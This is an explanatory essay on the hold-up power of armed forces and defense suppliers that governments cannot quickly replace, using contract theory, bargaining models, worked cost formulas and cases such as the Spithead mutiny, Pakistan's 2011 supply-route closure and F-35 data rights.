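# Hold-up power of armed forces and defense suppliers that governments cannot quickly replace

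## What hold-up is and when a defense provider has it

In economics, hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner who has come to depend on the relationship and cannot easily leave it. Economists have studied it mostly between firms, but governments face a version of it in defense. A defense provider is whoever supplies or operates a defense capability, which may be a manufacturer, a private army, the state's own armed forces, an ally or an AI system. A government that cannot quickly replace its provider may end up giving it more money or control than they originally agreed.

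Oliver Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) illustrates hold-up with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two sign a long contract covering quantity, quality and price. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can say at the outset which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to produce, and the contract may well allow the mine to deliver it. The plant can ask to renegotiate, but bringing coal from a different mine may be very expensive, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal.

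The contract in this story is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some future situations for the parties to bargain over later. The mine's owner also holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open, here which coal to dig. Hart and Sanford Grossman, who began working out the theory in 1983, concluded that owning something means having these rights over it. The plant could therefore protect itself by buying the mine in advance, since it could then order the manager to dig low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But a manager who needs the new owner's permission to try an idea, and must share the gains, has less reason to come up with one. Buying the mine also helps only to the extent that the plant could replace the manager, which is a serious limit when an army is in the manager's position.

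Hart assumes that the plant anticipates the squeeze, even though it cannot write a contract that would prevent it. The plant may therefore choose a site midway between several mines, accepting higher transport costs so that it can switch suppliers. Or the mine may pay the plant upfront to locate next door, which in effect compensates the plant for the later squeeze. So a side that later makes a concession may already have received part of its value in a generous opening offer.

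### Specific assets and quasi-rents

The plant is stuck because its site is a specific asset. A specific asset is equipment, skill, data or a location that is worth much more inside one relationship than in its next best use. The difference between those two values is the quasi-rent, which a partner can try to capture.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives an example in which the owner of a printing press leases its services to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere. The quasi-rent is $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. If there is no other customer near the site, the publisher could cut the payment by almost $3,000 before the owner would do better to move the press. If a second publisher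 nearby would pay $3,500, only $2,000 is at risk, since the owner would switch customers at any lower price. Paying off the press costs another $4,000 a day, so the owner only breaks even at $5,500 and would not have installed the press on those terms if they had expected a cut.

In that version the customer holds up the supplier. Klein and colleagues think the reverse may be more realistic: the press owner sees the publisher's profits rise, alleges breakdowns or heavy maintenance costs, and asks for more money. How well this works depends on how long the customer can wait. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Klein and colleagues suggest this is because a book, unlike a daily newspaper, can wait while the publisher finds another printer. Defense is like the newspaper in this respect, at least when an attack is possible at any time.

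Competition for the initial contract does not remove the danger of hold-up. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), describes how a contest among many bidders can turn into an exchange between very few parties once the contract is running, and can stay that way at renewal. Specific assets cause the change. Some, such as a site or a purpose-built machine, are plain from the start. Others accumulate during the work, above all the skill that people acquire by doing the job. A firm that narrowly won an open tender may, five years later, employ the only people who know how the system behaves, even if nobody has closed the market to competitors.

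### The same mechanism in defense

Harrison (2019), in *The Cold War*, a university lecture by the economic historian Mark Harrison, applies this reasoning to the purchase of weapons. Extended to any defense provider, it runs in four steps:

1. The government chooses a provider, perhaps from many candidates.
2. Each side adapts to the other. The government trains its people on the provider's equipment, builds sites and plans around it, and lets the alternatives lapse. The provider builds up facilities and skills that have few other uses.
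3. Something arises that the agreement does not settle. It may be a new kind of attack, a mission the provider dislikes, or simply the provider's demand for more pay or more say.
4. The government compares giving in with going without protection while it finds a substitute and gets it working. If giving in costs less, it has reason to grant a concession, which can be money, lower quality, autonomy or a change of policy.

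The third step happens easily in defense. Harrison points out that a ministry often cannot judge military equipment until it has bought and used it, and cannot specify in advance every aspect of quality that matters. In other markets, buyers with this problem protect themselves by returning to good suppliers and dropping bad ones. But when each contract is for a radically new product, past experience is a poor guide to the next purchase, and the hope of repeat business does little to keep the seller honest. Williamson notes that all complex contracts are incomplete, but most of the gaps are harmless because the parties resolve them as they go. The dangerous gaps involve large, unusual disturbances in which both sides have a great deal at stake, which war often causes.

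The four steps give a provider leverage only if the government depends on it, meaning that the government would lose something it could not soon replace by leaving the provider. Rival suppliers reduce this dependence, and other political aims increase it. In Harrison's examples, a ministry told to buy British or to save existing jobs has fewer suppliers to choose from.

Hold-up also requires a gap in the contract, but a gap in enforcement serves the provider nearly as well as a gap in wording. Klein and colleagues note that a press owner can credibly threaten to withdraw the press even when doing so is illegal and a court might forbid it, because even a very short stoppage costs the newspaper a great deal. A government under attack has even less time for litigation.

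The provider must be able to withhold something. A manufacturer that has delivered its last rifle and owes no further service has little to withhold, whereas one that still supplies spare parts, software updates or crews can stop supplying them. Residual control rights matter here because they determine who can halt the service without first asking the other side.

The government must also believe the provider's threat to stop work, even though stopping would hurt the provider too. Harrison sums up the hold-up as a message: "Pay me – or I will hurt you more than you can hurt me." In his simple version, the ministry has spent an amount S on finding and vetting the contractor, and the contractor has spent F on specialized facilities. The ministry will tolerate a quality shortfall worth up to S before it searches again, and the contractor will absorb unpaid costs of up to F before it abandons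 its plant. A contractor with plenty of civilian customers loses less by walking away, so its threat is easier to believe. However, S covers only the cost of searching again and leaves out the government's loss of protection in the meantime, which is usually larger when the provider is an armed force.

Since both sides have sunk money into the relationship, either can hold up the other. Harrison, following the economist William Rogerson, calls the contractor's fear of the government the standard form of the problem in defense. A firm declines to build specialized plant because the state may take the profits afterward. In December 1936 Hermann Göring demanded that German steel firms invest in facilities to use low-grade domestic iron ore. The firms refused because they expected higher costs, the loss of export markets and too much dependence on government orders. The state then set up its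 own steel company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring. A provider's leverage over a government is therefore the harm it can inflict minus the harm it stands to suffer.

### How hold-up differs from monopoly pricing and from a coup

A monopolist can charge even a first-time customer a high price because rivals cannot enter the market, whereas hold-up requires a customer who has already committed. Klein and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. In one, anyone can enter the market, but an installed machine is so costly to move that its owner and its user can each exploit the other. The machine earns a quasi-rent even though there is no monopoly. In the other, the law keeps rivals out and so creates a monopoly, but there is no quasi-rent because the asset can move to another user at no loss.

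Defense markets often have both ordinary market power and hold-up. Contractors are few, the government is the main or only buyer, and the opening price already depends on bargaining strength, as Harrison shows for a market with one seller and one buyer. Timing helps to separate the two effects. The price a sole supplier could have charged before the government adapted to it reflects ordinary market power, and anything it can add afterward because the government has adapted is hold-up. This matters for policy because inviting more bidders to the first tender lowers the monopoly price but may do nothing to limit hold-up five years later.

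Hold-up by armed forces is also distinct from a coup. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. Its dataset leaves out Argentina in 1959, when military pressure forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, because Frondizi stayed in office. It also leaves out a revolt by a handful of Nepalese police over inferior food rations, which never challenged the prime minister. Both episodes look more like bargaining over terms than a seizure of power.

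An event that falls short of a coup is not necessarily a hold-up, though. In December 1964 South Vietnam's military leaders dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but left President Phan Khac Suu in place. Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup either, but it was not a hold-up, because the officers took what they wanted by force rather than negotiating for it.

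The provider's aim distinguishes hold-up from a coup better than its methods do. Taylor, in *Politics and the Russian Army*, separates the question of who rules from disputes over defense policy, such as budgets, doctrine and procurement, and from disputes over other domestic policy. A provider engaged in hold-up wants a concession on defense or other domestic policy, and it needs a government in office to grant it. The method can be the same in all three areas. Taylor observes that an army can sometimes influence who rules as much by staying in its barracks as by leaving them, and he counts threats of noncooperation as military intervention when officers use them to change the leadership. Refusing to fight until the president resigns therefore belongs with coups, even if a dataset classifies it differently, while refusing to fight until pay improves is hold-up.

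### Whether a theory of firms applies to armed forces

Economists built this theory for firms that trade under the protection of courts, so applying it to armed forces needs justification. Williamson reports that more than 800 empirical tests had been done by 2006 and that they broadly support the theory for firms. But the theory relies on courts. Williamson notes that even when business partners settle nearly everything between themselves, the possibility of a final appeal to a judge limits what each can threaten. A court order is unlikely to restrain an army that has stopped obeying its government.

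Without courts, a provider has more room to exploit its contract, since no outsider will enforce even clear clauses. Any concession it wins is also less secure, because a government that promises autonomy under pressure can withdraw it once the pressure has passed. A provider that expects this will prefer concessions that benefit it immediately.

Relations between states offer the closest test, since no court reliably enforces agreements there either. Spruyt (2009), in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America*, applies Hart's ideas to agreements in which one state uses another's territory. He argues that whoever holds the residual control rights has the advantage in renegotiation, even against a much stronger partner, and that this has been the case between the United States and many of the weaker countries that host its bases. Uzbekistan, which kept those rights over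 an American base, expelled the United States in July 2005 after Russia signaled that it would offer a security relationship that interfered less in Uzbek internal affairs. The case supports the claim that control can give a state leverage without military strength. It is weaker support for hold-up by a defender, because Uzbekistan supplied land rather than protection.

Defense suppliers had leverage even under the Soviet dictatorship. Harrison finds that where quality mattered, the defense ministry often struggled to place contracts. Producers refused them, or insisted on terms based on high costs, and then skimped on quality, despite the military officers stationed in every defense factory to reject bad work. They did this even though plans and contracts were compulsory and the state paid for investment and covered losses, which should have left them no reason to hold up their only customer.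 Since Stalin's government could not stop this by command, a supplier's leverage does not depend on liberal courts. However, these suppliers made weapons and did not command the troops who used them.

Private military companies are providers that do fight, and Fredland (2004) applies Williamson's approach to them in *Outsourcing Military Force*. He concludes that contractual hazards sharply limit their role in combat and combat support, even for poor countries with weak governments and despite large potential savings, while the market for training and support keeps growing. This roughly fits the power plant example, since governments hire outsiders for work where they can tolerate a letdown. Recorded cases of hold-up may therefore understate the danger, because the governments that feared it most will have avoided becoming dependent.

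The formal models that Hart describes assume that both sides can see what the contract left out and always reach an efficient bargain in the end. Supply continues in these models, and the harm comes from investments that people avoided making earlier. Williamson puts more weight on bargaining that itself goes wrong. His version suits armed forces better, because a force that stops work during a crisis to improve its terms can cause losses that no later agreement will reverse.

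## How large a concession an irreplaceable force can demand

The most that a government has reason to concede to its defense provider is what it would lose by dismissing the provider and waiting for a substitute. This replacement loss, L, is

L = K + (1 − s)vT

K is the switching cost, the one-time expense of changing providers. T is the replacement time, the number of months between the dismissal and the day an adequate substitute starts work. The monthly value of protection, net of the provider's normal pay, is v. The stopgap share, s, is the fraction of the lost protection that other means, such as an ally's troops, supply in the meantime. A government that weighs only the present dispute should refuse any demand above L, because dismissing the provider would then be cheaper than conceding.

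Suppose that a country without its force would run a 1.5 percent risk each month of an attack that does $1 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $15 million a month. If the force prevents all of it for $5 million a month in normal pay, v is $10 million. Suppose also that a replacement takes 24 months, that other means cover a fifth of the gap, and that switching costs $30 million. L is then $30 million + 0.8 × $10 million × 24 = $222 million.

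Changing one term at a time gives:

| Change | Calculation | L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 + 0.8 × 10 × 24 | 222 |
| Replacement takes 6 months | 30 + 0.8 × 10 × 6 | 78 |
| Stopgap covers half the gap | 30 + 0.5 × 10 × 24 | 150 |
| War raises v to 50 | 30 + 0.8 × 50 × 24 | 990 |

Slow replacement raises L far more in wartime because v and T are multiplied. An extra month without the force adds 8 to L in peace and 40 in war. But the figure of 990 assumes the war lasts the full 24 months. If it ends after six and v returns to 10, L is 30 + 0.8 × (50 × 6 + 10 × 18) = 414.

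A dispute between Pakistan and the United States gives a real example of such numbers, although Pakistan supplied a transit route rather than troops. After American airstrikes killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan closed the roads that carried 30 percent of NATO's supplies into Afghanistan. The alliance sent the goods through Central Asia instead, and the cost rose from $17 million a month to $104 million, according to Pentagon figures reported in ABC News' *Afghanistan War* (2012). The new route was therefore a nearly complete substitute, but it cost about $87 million more a month. A defense official later put the increase at $100 million.

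Pakistan reportedly wanted $5,000 a truck, up from $250. Its officials said this was still half the cost of the northern route, and Critical Threats' *Failure in Chicago* suggests that they had worked out what the United States would pay for the alternative. In May 2012, The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan's price* reported a tentative accord at $1,500 to $1,800 a truck, or nearly $1 million a day. With the same traffic, $5,000 a truck would have come to roughly $85 million to $100 million a month. That is about the whole extra cost of going around Pakistan, so the opening demand was close to the most the United States could be expected to pay. The tentative accord was about a third of that demand.

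### From the ceiling to a likely price

A provider usually gets less than L because it also loses an amount, c, if the relationship ends. For a private army, c includes income it cannot earn elsewhere, and for a national army it includes careers and pensions. If the two sides agree on a concession x, the government is better off by L − x than after a dismissal, and the provider by c + x.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that two rational and equally skilled bargainers will choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, here (L − x)(c + x). The product is largest at x = (L − c)/2. With L = 222 and c = 42, the concession is 90, which leaves each side 132 better off than if they had parted. The economist Rasmusen explains the equal split intuitively by pointing out that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. *Noncooperative Models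 of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the theory that grew out of Nash's proposal.

When c exceeds L, the concession turns negative and the government can demand one from the provider instead. With c = 300, for example, the provider would accept terms worth 39 less than it had been promised. A specialized contractor might be in this position if its only customer has several suppliers.

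The equal split is a reference point, not a forecast. In Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers and both dislike delay. They divide the joint gain equally if they are equally impatient and can answer each other quickly, but each side's share rises with the other's impatience. If a government with an enemy at the border discounted the future at three times the provider's rate, the provider would take three quarters of the joint gain of 264, raising the concession from 90 to 156. If each side instead lost a fixed sum for every round of delay, the side with the smaller loss would take nearly everything.

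A provider that could bind itself to one final offer could get almost the full 222. Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can often do this. The other side can dismiss a "last offer" as bluster unless whoever made it would benefit from carrying out the threat.

### Stopgaps and full replacements

The split of (L − c)/2 assumes that the government dismisses the force if talks fail. In many disputes, though, neither side wants to end the relationship. The force stops work, the government endures the stoppage, and the talks continue. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyzes two reasons for reaching agreement, dislike of delay and fear that the talks will break down, and is the basis of the outside-option principle. Under this principle, an alternative that ends the relationship affects the deal only if a bargainer would do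 better by taking it. Even then, it only caps what the other side can get. Each side's income during the dispute, however, shifts the split directly.

The earlier formula still applies when both sides mainly fear that the quarrel will destroy the relationship. If they can continue a stoppage indefinitely, its monthly costs matter instead.

Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, illustrate the principle with General Motors and the United Auto Workers. The union builds up a strike fund and the company builds up inventories to make holding out cheaper. But the union does not seriously consider having its members resign for good, and the company does not consider replacing them all. They conclude that a law making it costlier to discharge the workforce during a stoppage would not change the wage.

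The same reasoning changes the worked example. Suppose the force stops work to get a monthly raise in a five-year agreement. During the stoppage, the government loses (1 − s)v = 8 a month and the force loses 2 a month in pay that it cannot make up elsewhere. An equal split gives a raise of (8 − 2)/2 = 3 a month, or 180 over the five years without discounting. This is less than the 222 that dismissal would cost, so the government cannot credibly threaten dismissal.

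Suppose the government can improve its alternatives before the dispute. Cutting the replacement time from 24 months to 20 lowers L to 190 but does not change the raise. Cutting it to 12 months lowers L to 126, which is then the most the force can get. Raising the stopgap share from 0.2 to 0.5 halves the raise to 1.5 a month, even if full replacement still takes 24 months. A partial substitute that is ready on the first day therefore helps in any stoppage, while a full replacement helps only if it is quick and cheap enough to beat the deal on offer.

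A stopgap also has to last to reduce the concession much. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* (Cramton and Tracy 1994) models strikes whose costs change partway through, for instance when inventories run out. If both sides know what is at stake, the settlement is an average of the early and late bargaining positions, weighted by how much of the contract period each would cover if the strike never ended. In a three-year contract with a change after 30 days, the later position gets 97 percent of the weight, even if the strike ends before the change. A government whose stopgap covers half the gap for a month and a fifth of it afterward would cut a three-year raise only from 3 to about 2.96 a month.

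The distinction between a stopgap and a replacement is also less sharp in Cramton and Tracy's model, where workers whom a firm hires and trains during a strike lower its later dispute costs. If a government can build up a substitute force during the stoppage while remaining willing to take the old one back, even a slow replacement reduces, from the start, the concession the old force can demand.

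The evidence for the outside-option principle comes from small-scale bargaining. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found that the principle predicted results well compared with the conventional method, which treats the outside option as the starting point for the split. But the theory's conclusions depend on how the bargaining is modeled. In a 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues note that a threat to leave may become credible if a bargainer can walk out right after the other side refuses an offer, and that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions using a somewhat different model.

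### Timing and repeated demands

A provider gains the most by making its demand when the threat is greatest. In the worked example, a provider that makes its demand at the start of a six-month war can get at most 414, and with c = 42 an equal split gives it 186. If it waits until peace returns, it gets 90.

The seamen of Britain's Channel Fleet petitioned the Admiralty in February 1797. In April, when they had orders to sail against a threatened French invasion, they mutinied at the Spithead anchorage, according to The Independent's *Echoes of a historic mutiny*. Aldridge's *Spithead naval mutiny* describes the episode as in effect a strike, which immobilized the fleet from 16 April to 14 May. A royal pardon arrived on 23 April, but the men held out because they had no evidence that Parliament had voted the money for their pay raise. They received that assurance only on 10 May. According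 to Johnston's *Justified in their Actions*, they won a general pardon and the navy's first pay raise in a century.

War can also raise the provider's own loss, which reduces the concession it can demand. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) model a general who is considering a coup. If he seizes power he must still defeat the enemy, so a grave threat that everyone recognizes gives him a reason to stay loyal. An army that refuses to fight faces a similar problem if it lives in the country it defends. Suppose a long war raises the government's loss, L, to 990 and the provider's loss, c, to 600. An equal split then gives the provider 195, about twice the peacetime figure. A mercenary force that can simply leave might still have c = 42, and could get 474.

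Even a national army can lose little by refusing to defend the government if the threat comes from within the country. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can betray a dictator by declining to put down an uprising, and that competent militaries often survive a change of regime intact.

McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups to be less likely during wars and international crises. One of the studies attributes this partly to rulers' ability to credibly promise the military money during a crisis. If that is right, coups may be rarer because officers are getting concessions. The findings therefore do not show that armies bargain less at such times.

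A single payment also leaves the government as dependent as before, so the provider can make further demands. If the government expects three demands of 90 before it can end that dependence, meeting them all will cost 270. Dismissing the provider at the first demand would cost 222, which is cheaper as long as the next provider does not make the same demands.

Paying once while preparing a substitute may be cheaper than either. After 12 months of preparation, the switching cost has already been spent and L falls to 0.8 × 10 × 12 = 96. A provider that notices the preparations has a reason to make its next demand early, so the government has a reason to hide them.

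A government that has conceded once may also punish the next group that makes demands. A mutiny at the Nore anchorage in the same year as Spithead had largely similar causes, but it ended in dozens of courts-martial and more than thirty hangings. The government may have been unwilling to concede twice, although one pair of mutinies cannot rule out other explanations.

### How expected hold-up leads to weaker defense

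A government that expects these demands can spend in advance to reduce them. Klein and colleagues note that a publisher who fears hold-up may keep standby facilities that would not otherwise be worth having. In the worked example, a standby arrangement that raises the stopgap share from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the equal-split concession from 90 to 54. A government certain of one dispute would pay up to 36 for the arrangement, even if it never expected to use it. Much of this spending is waste for society as a whole, because a concession only moves money between the two sides, while standby facilities use up real resources.

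The government may choose a worse force because it is easier to replace. Suppose an alternative to the force in the example provides 8 a month instead of 10 but takes only 6 months to replace. Over five years, it provides 120 less in protection. But its L is about 68, so each dispute with it would cost the government only about 13 instead of 90. With one dispute in five years, the better force is still worth having, because the weaker one would save only about 77. With two, choosing the weaker force saves about 154, which outweighs the lost protection, although it leaves the government less safe.

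Research on civil-military relations describes similar choices, though it usually concerns rulers who fear a coup. McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler who knows the size of the threat will sometimes give the army fewer resources than defense requires, to keep it loyal. They cite Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who deliberately limited his military's power, and Costa Rica, which has no military. They also summarize an earlier model by Timothy Besley and James Robinson, in which a ruler who cannot credibly promise high enough pay keeps the army small.

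Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* describes an elite that builds a strong military instead of keeping it weak, and must then either make concessions to keep it obedient or risk its turning against them. McMahon and Slantchev's model suggests that rulers underinvest less in the army when a threat is both large and well understood, because the army then has its own reasons to stay loyal. The danger is greatest when officers know more about the threat than the ruler does. The ruler may then underestimate the threat and leave the army too weak to meet it, or overestimate it and fund an army strong enough to stage a coup.

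### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that both sides know L. In practice, the provider has to guess how badly the government needs it, and the government may endure a stoppage to show that it can cope. Cramton and Tracy find that disputes last longer when their cost is due to rise. In their benchmark case, a strike costs a quarter of the value of the work and lasts 32 days on average. If the cost jumps to three quarters after 30 days, the average rises to 61 days, because there is more to gain from convincing the other side that one can hold out. If the cost instead drops to 5 percent, the average is 7 days. A government whose stopgap will soon run out may therefore face a longer and more expensive stoppage.

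L is also an average over very different outcomes. In the example, a country with no protection for 24 months has about a 30 percent chance of at least one attack, with damage of 1,000 each time. A cautious government might concede more than L to avoid that risk.

Precedent, by contrast, reduces the concession a provider can obtain. If other providers are watching, a concession of 90 to one of them may lead the rest to demand the same. The government may then refuse a demand well below L to discourage later ones.

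Pride can matter more than money. Pakistan's demand for an apology was the biggest obstacle to reopening its supply routes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan reopens NATO supply routes to Afghanistan* (2012). Washington had expressed regret but balked at apologizing, because American military investigators held that the Pakistani soldiers had fired first. Rerouting cost about $100 million a month during the dispute. In July 2012 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States was sorry, and Pakistan reopened the roads without charging a transit fee. Fees alone therefore don't measure what Pakistan gained from seven months of pressure. Its government also feared losing American aid.

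Some concessions, such as a veto over military operations, are hard to divide. Suppose granting a veto would harm the government as much as losing 150. The government might agree, since this is below the L of 222, even though an equal split in money would have cost it only 90. If the harm were equivalent to losing 300, the government should refuse. If the force will accept nothing else, the relationship then ends, even though a cash payment could have left both sides better off. The harm from a veto is hard to estimate because the government does not know in advance which operations the force will block.

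## Why armed forces are slow and costly to replace

A government that dismisses its defense provider has to rebuild whatever the provider controls or takes with it. This rebuilding determines the switching cost, K, and much of the replacement time, T. *A Transactions Cost Economics Approach to Defense Acquisition Management* (Franck, Dillard and Melese, 2006) applies Williamson's theory of specific assets to American weapons buying. Specific assets include sites, specialized equipment, human skills, and dedicated assets, which are facilities a supplier builds to serve one particular customer.

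A replacement force needs somewhere to train and operate, so a provider that owns its airfields is harder to replace than one that uses the government's. The US Air Force closed at least five of its main bases for training new pilots between 1973 and 1997, and four remain. *Hurry Up and Wait*, Lara's (2024) dissertation on the shortage of fighter pilots, reports that the service has never reached its target of 1,500 new pilots a year with those four. In 2022 it trained 1,276.

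The US Navy cannot take over repairs of some specialized systems on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, because their manufacturers hold the spare parts, special tools and technical data. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes a case in which a crane's hydraulic motor broke and a qualified repair firm would not complete the job without the manufacturer present. The ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

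A supplier may also refuse to buy specialized equipment because it fears hold-up by the government. According to Franck and colleagues, General Dynamics would not invest in tools to automate riveting because it did not know how many F-16 fighters the Air Force would order. Workers at first riveted the wings by hand, which left less special equipment for a rival to match but made the aircraft more expensive to build.

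Dedicated assets limit how fast suppliers can expand. A 2025 study by the F-35 fighter's main contractor found that suppliers could not make enough of 48 parts, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The program plans to spend more than $7 billion on additional parts and materials, but officials from all three American services that fly the F-35 were unsure whether industry could meet the extra demand.

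### Making a fighter pilot

Training a pilot to basic qualification, the stage at which they can fly the aircraft safely and perform basic maneuvers, costs an estimated $5.6 million for the F-16, $10.2 million for the F-35A, $10.9 million for the F-22 and $1.1 million for the C-17 transport, in 2018 dollars. The estimates come from RAND, an American research organization, and appear in The National Interest's *How Much Does It Cost to Train a U.S. Air Force Pilot?*

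Fighter pilots join a combat squadron about three years after selection and need another two to three years of supervised flying to count as experienced. An F-16 pilot counts as experienced after qualifying to lead a formation. Lara estimates that the whole process takes up to five and a half years and costs at least $8 million to $10 million per pilot. The last stage usually takes well over 200 flight hours at about $10,800 an hour, which adds at least $2 million.

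A squadron of 21 F-16s has places for about 26 pilots, and in Lara's planning example about 14 of them are experienced. Replacing those 14 would cost at least $112 million to $140 million. The delay could matter more than the expense. In the earlier worked example, lengthening the replacement time from 24 to 66 months raises L from $222 million to $558 million, assuming the new force provides no protection until its pilots are experienced.

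More money would speed up some of this. Lara describes a formula that Air Force planners use to estimate how many experienced pilots a squadron can produce. Suppose that each of 21 aircraft makes 14.62 flights a month, that inexperienced pilots get 45 percent of the flights, and that each needs 208 flights to become experienced. The yearly output is then

21 × 14.62 × 12 × 0.45 / 208 ≈ 8 pilots.

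More aircraft, fuel and mechanics would increase the number of flights and therefore the output, but the formula does not account for limits on the number of instructors. Every flight in the course for a higher qualification needs at least one instructor, and some need up to six other aircraft in support. The Air Force draws its instructors from its own experienced pilots. In 2021 it began admitting qualified civilian pilots by a shorter route, but not to fly fighters.

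Taking in more new pilots can worsen the shortage of experienced ones. RAND researchers call a squadron "broken" when it has more than 120 percent of its planned number of pilots and fewer than 40 percent of them are experienced. In such a squadron, many new pilots cannot fly enough to qualify as experienced during a three-year posting.

Money shortens a delay when people can do the work in parallel, or when someone with the missing skill is willing to sell it. It helps much less when each stage depends on people who have completed the previous one. Bonuses can persuade experienced pilots to stay, and the $50,000 annual maximum Congress set for 2023 is small compared with the $8 million cost of a replacement. Even so, the Air Force has been short of about 2,000 pilots for more than twenty years, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025).

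The Mitchell Institute argues that a war against a comparable opponent requires a much higher ratio of experienced pilots than the peacetime minimum. A government in a hurry could send less experienced pilots into combat, but it would risk falling short of that ratio.

Some of a force's skill also belongs to the team as a whole. The RAND researchers rate a squadron as healthy when about 60 percent of its pilots are experienced. When a squadron has too few instructors or formation leaders for its trainees, training stalls, however competent each person is. A government that hired a former provider's pilots one at a time might therefore still lack a working squadron.

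### Technical data and the F-35

A government that owns a weapon may still need the manufacturer to repair it. GAO examined five American weapon programs in 2025 and found that all relied on single suppliers for maintenance because they lacked technical data or the rights to use it. Maintainers of the F/A-18 fighter, for example, have tried for more than a decade to buy the rights to certain radio-frequency cables. They considered copying the cables or stockpiling them, found both too expensive, and now take them from grounded aircraft.

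U.S. law gives the Pentagon unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, but not to detailed manufacturing or process data. Many repairs require that data, so officials and contractors disagree about what the government may have.

Military maintainers cannot fix significant corrosion on the F-35 without the contractor's help, and the contractor has too few staff to respond promptly. The data the program officially receives is often out of date, so officials pay for access to the contractor's own computer systems to get current data. The contractor could withhold that access or charge more for it.

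GAO warned in 2014 that if a program does not consider data rights early, they may be unavailable or unaffordable later. By 2023, F-35 officials were reporting that many projects to improve maintenance had never started, often because the data was expensive and negotiations were slow. As of March 2026, the Pentagon had set up teams to transfer some of the contractor's support work to the services, but GAO still listed its 2023 recommendation as partially addressed.

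The share of time that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. A recovery plan calls for $13.7 billion in additional spending through 2031, but GAO finds that it does not solve the problem of access to data. Data rights explain only part of the decline, which the program office also blames on shortages of parts, slow repairs and years of underinvestment in support. Its officials said that performance targets in the contract were lower than the services required partly because the contractor has "a lot of leverage in negotiations."

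The Army had more success getting data and data rights for its Stryker combat vehicles while companies were still competing. It never managed to buy unlimited data rights for the basic vehicle, and in 2024 it signed a support contract with the sole supplier for about $534 million over five years. That figure is the full price of the support, not an estimate of any overcharge. For a later version with a bigger gun, the Army gave bidders credit for offering more data rights and obtained a comprehensive set of data. But contractors may raise their prices or decline to bid if they are asked for everything at the start.

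A new provider's staff also need security clearances, and the government has to approve its software for use on classified networks. These checks add less to L if they can run alongside other preparations. In the worked example, six months of checks that begin only when the new force is otherwise ready would add 0.8 × $10 million × 6 = $48 million. If the checks finished during training, they would add only their administrative cost.

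### When a low opening bid makes up for later overcharging

Suppliers that expect to lock in a customer have a reason to charge little at first. Klemperer (2005) surveys the theory in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*. In *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, Farrell and Klemperer explain that firms compete for later power over customers through introductory offers and price wars, and that this can adequately replace ordinary competition. Franck and colleagues describe how a defense contractor wins with a low bid, expecting to charge high prices for later changes to the contract.

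Suppose a service costs any supplier $100 million per period and the government needs it for two periods. Changing suppliers between the periods would cost the government $30 million. A rival would charge $100 million in the second period, so the incumbent can charge up to $130 million. If several identical firms foresee this $30 million profit, they will compete for it by lowering their first-period bids, and the winning bid will be $70 million. The government then pays $200 million in total, the same as without lock-in.

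The discount falls short if bidders cannot finance such a large initial loss, if too few firms compete, or if lock-in turns out to be stronger than anyone expected:

| Situation | First price | Second price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several bidders foresee the lock-in | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| No bidder can afford to go below 85 | 85 | 130 | 215 |
| A single bidder charges its cost at first | 100 | 130 | 230 |
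| An unforeseen war raises the cost of leaving to 90 | 70 | 190 | 260 |

Even when bidders anticipate the risk of war, the government pays most in wartime, when its budget is already under strain. Suppose bidders expect a one-in-four chance that the cost of leaving will be 90 instead of 30. Their average later profit is then 45, and the winning bid is 55. The government still pays 200 on average, but it pays 185 if peace lasts and 245 if war comes.

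Lock-in can also keep out a cheaper supplier. If a rival could provide the second period for 80, the incumbent could charge just under 110 and still keep the contract, because switching would cost the government 30 and save it less than that.

Sometimes a government can agree on later prices before it depends on a supplier. Franck and colleagues describe a case from 1990 in which LTV Corporation included maximum production prices in its bid to develop an Army missile. The Army used these price options a few days before they expired, in time to get missiles for the Gulf War. This approach suits a product that both sides can specify in advance. It offers little protection against a provider that later demands autonomy or a veto over operations, and an early discount may not make up for such a demand.

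### What Europe would need to replace American forces

In 2025 the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated what European NATO members would need if the United States withdrew. Directly replacing key parts of the American contribution would cost about $1 trillion, according to RealClearWorld's *Defending Europe Without the United States* (2025), which summarizes the study. The purchases would include 600 tanks, 400 fighter jets and 10 nuclear submarines (The National, 2025).

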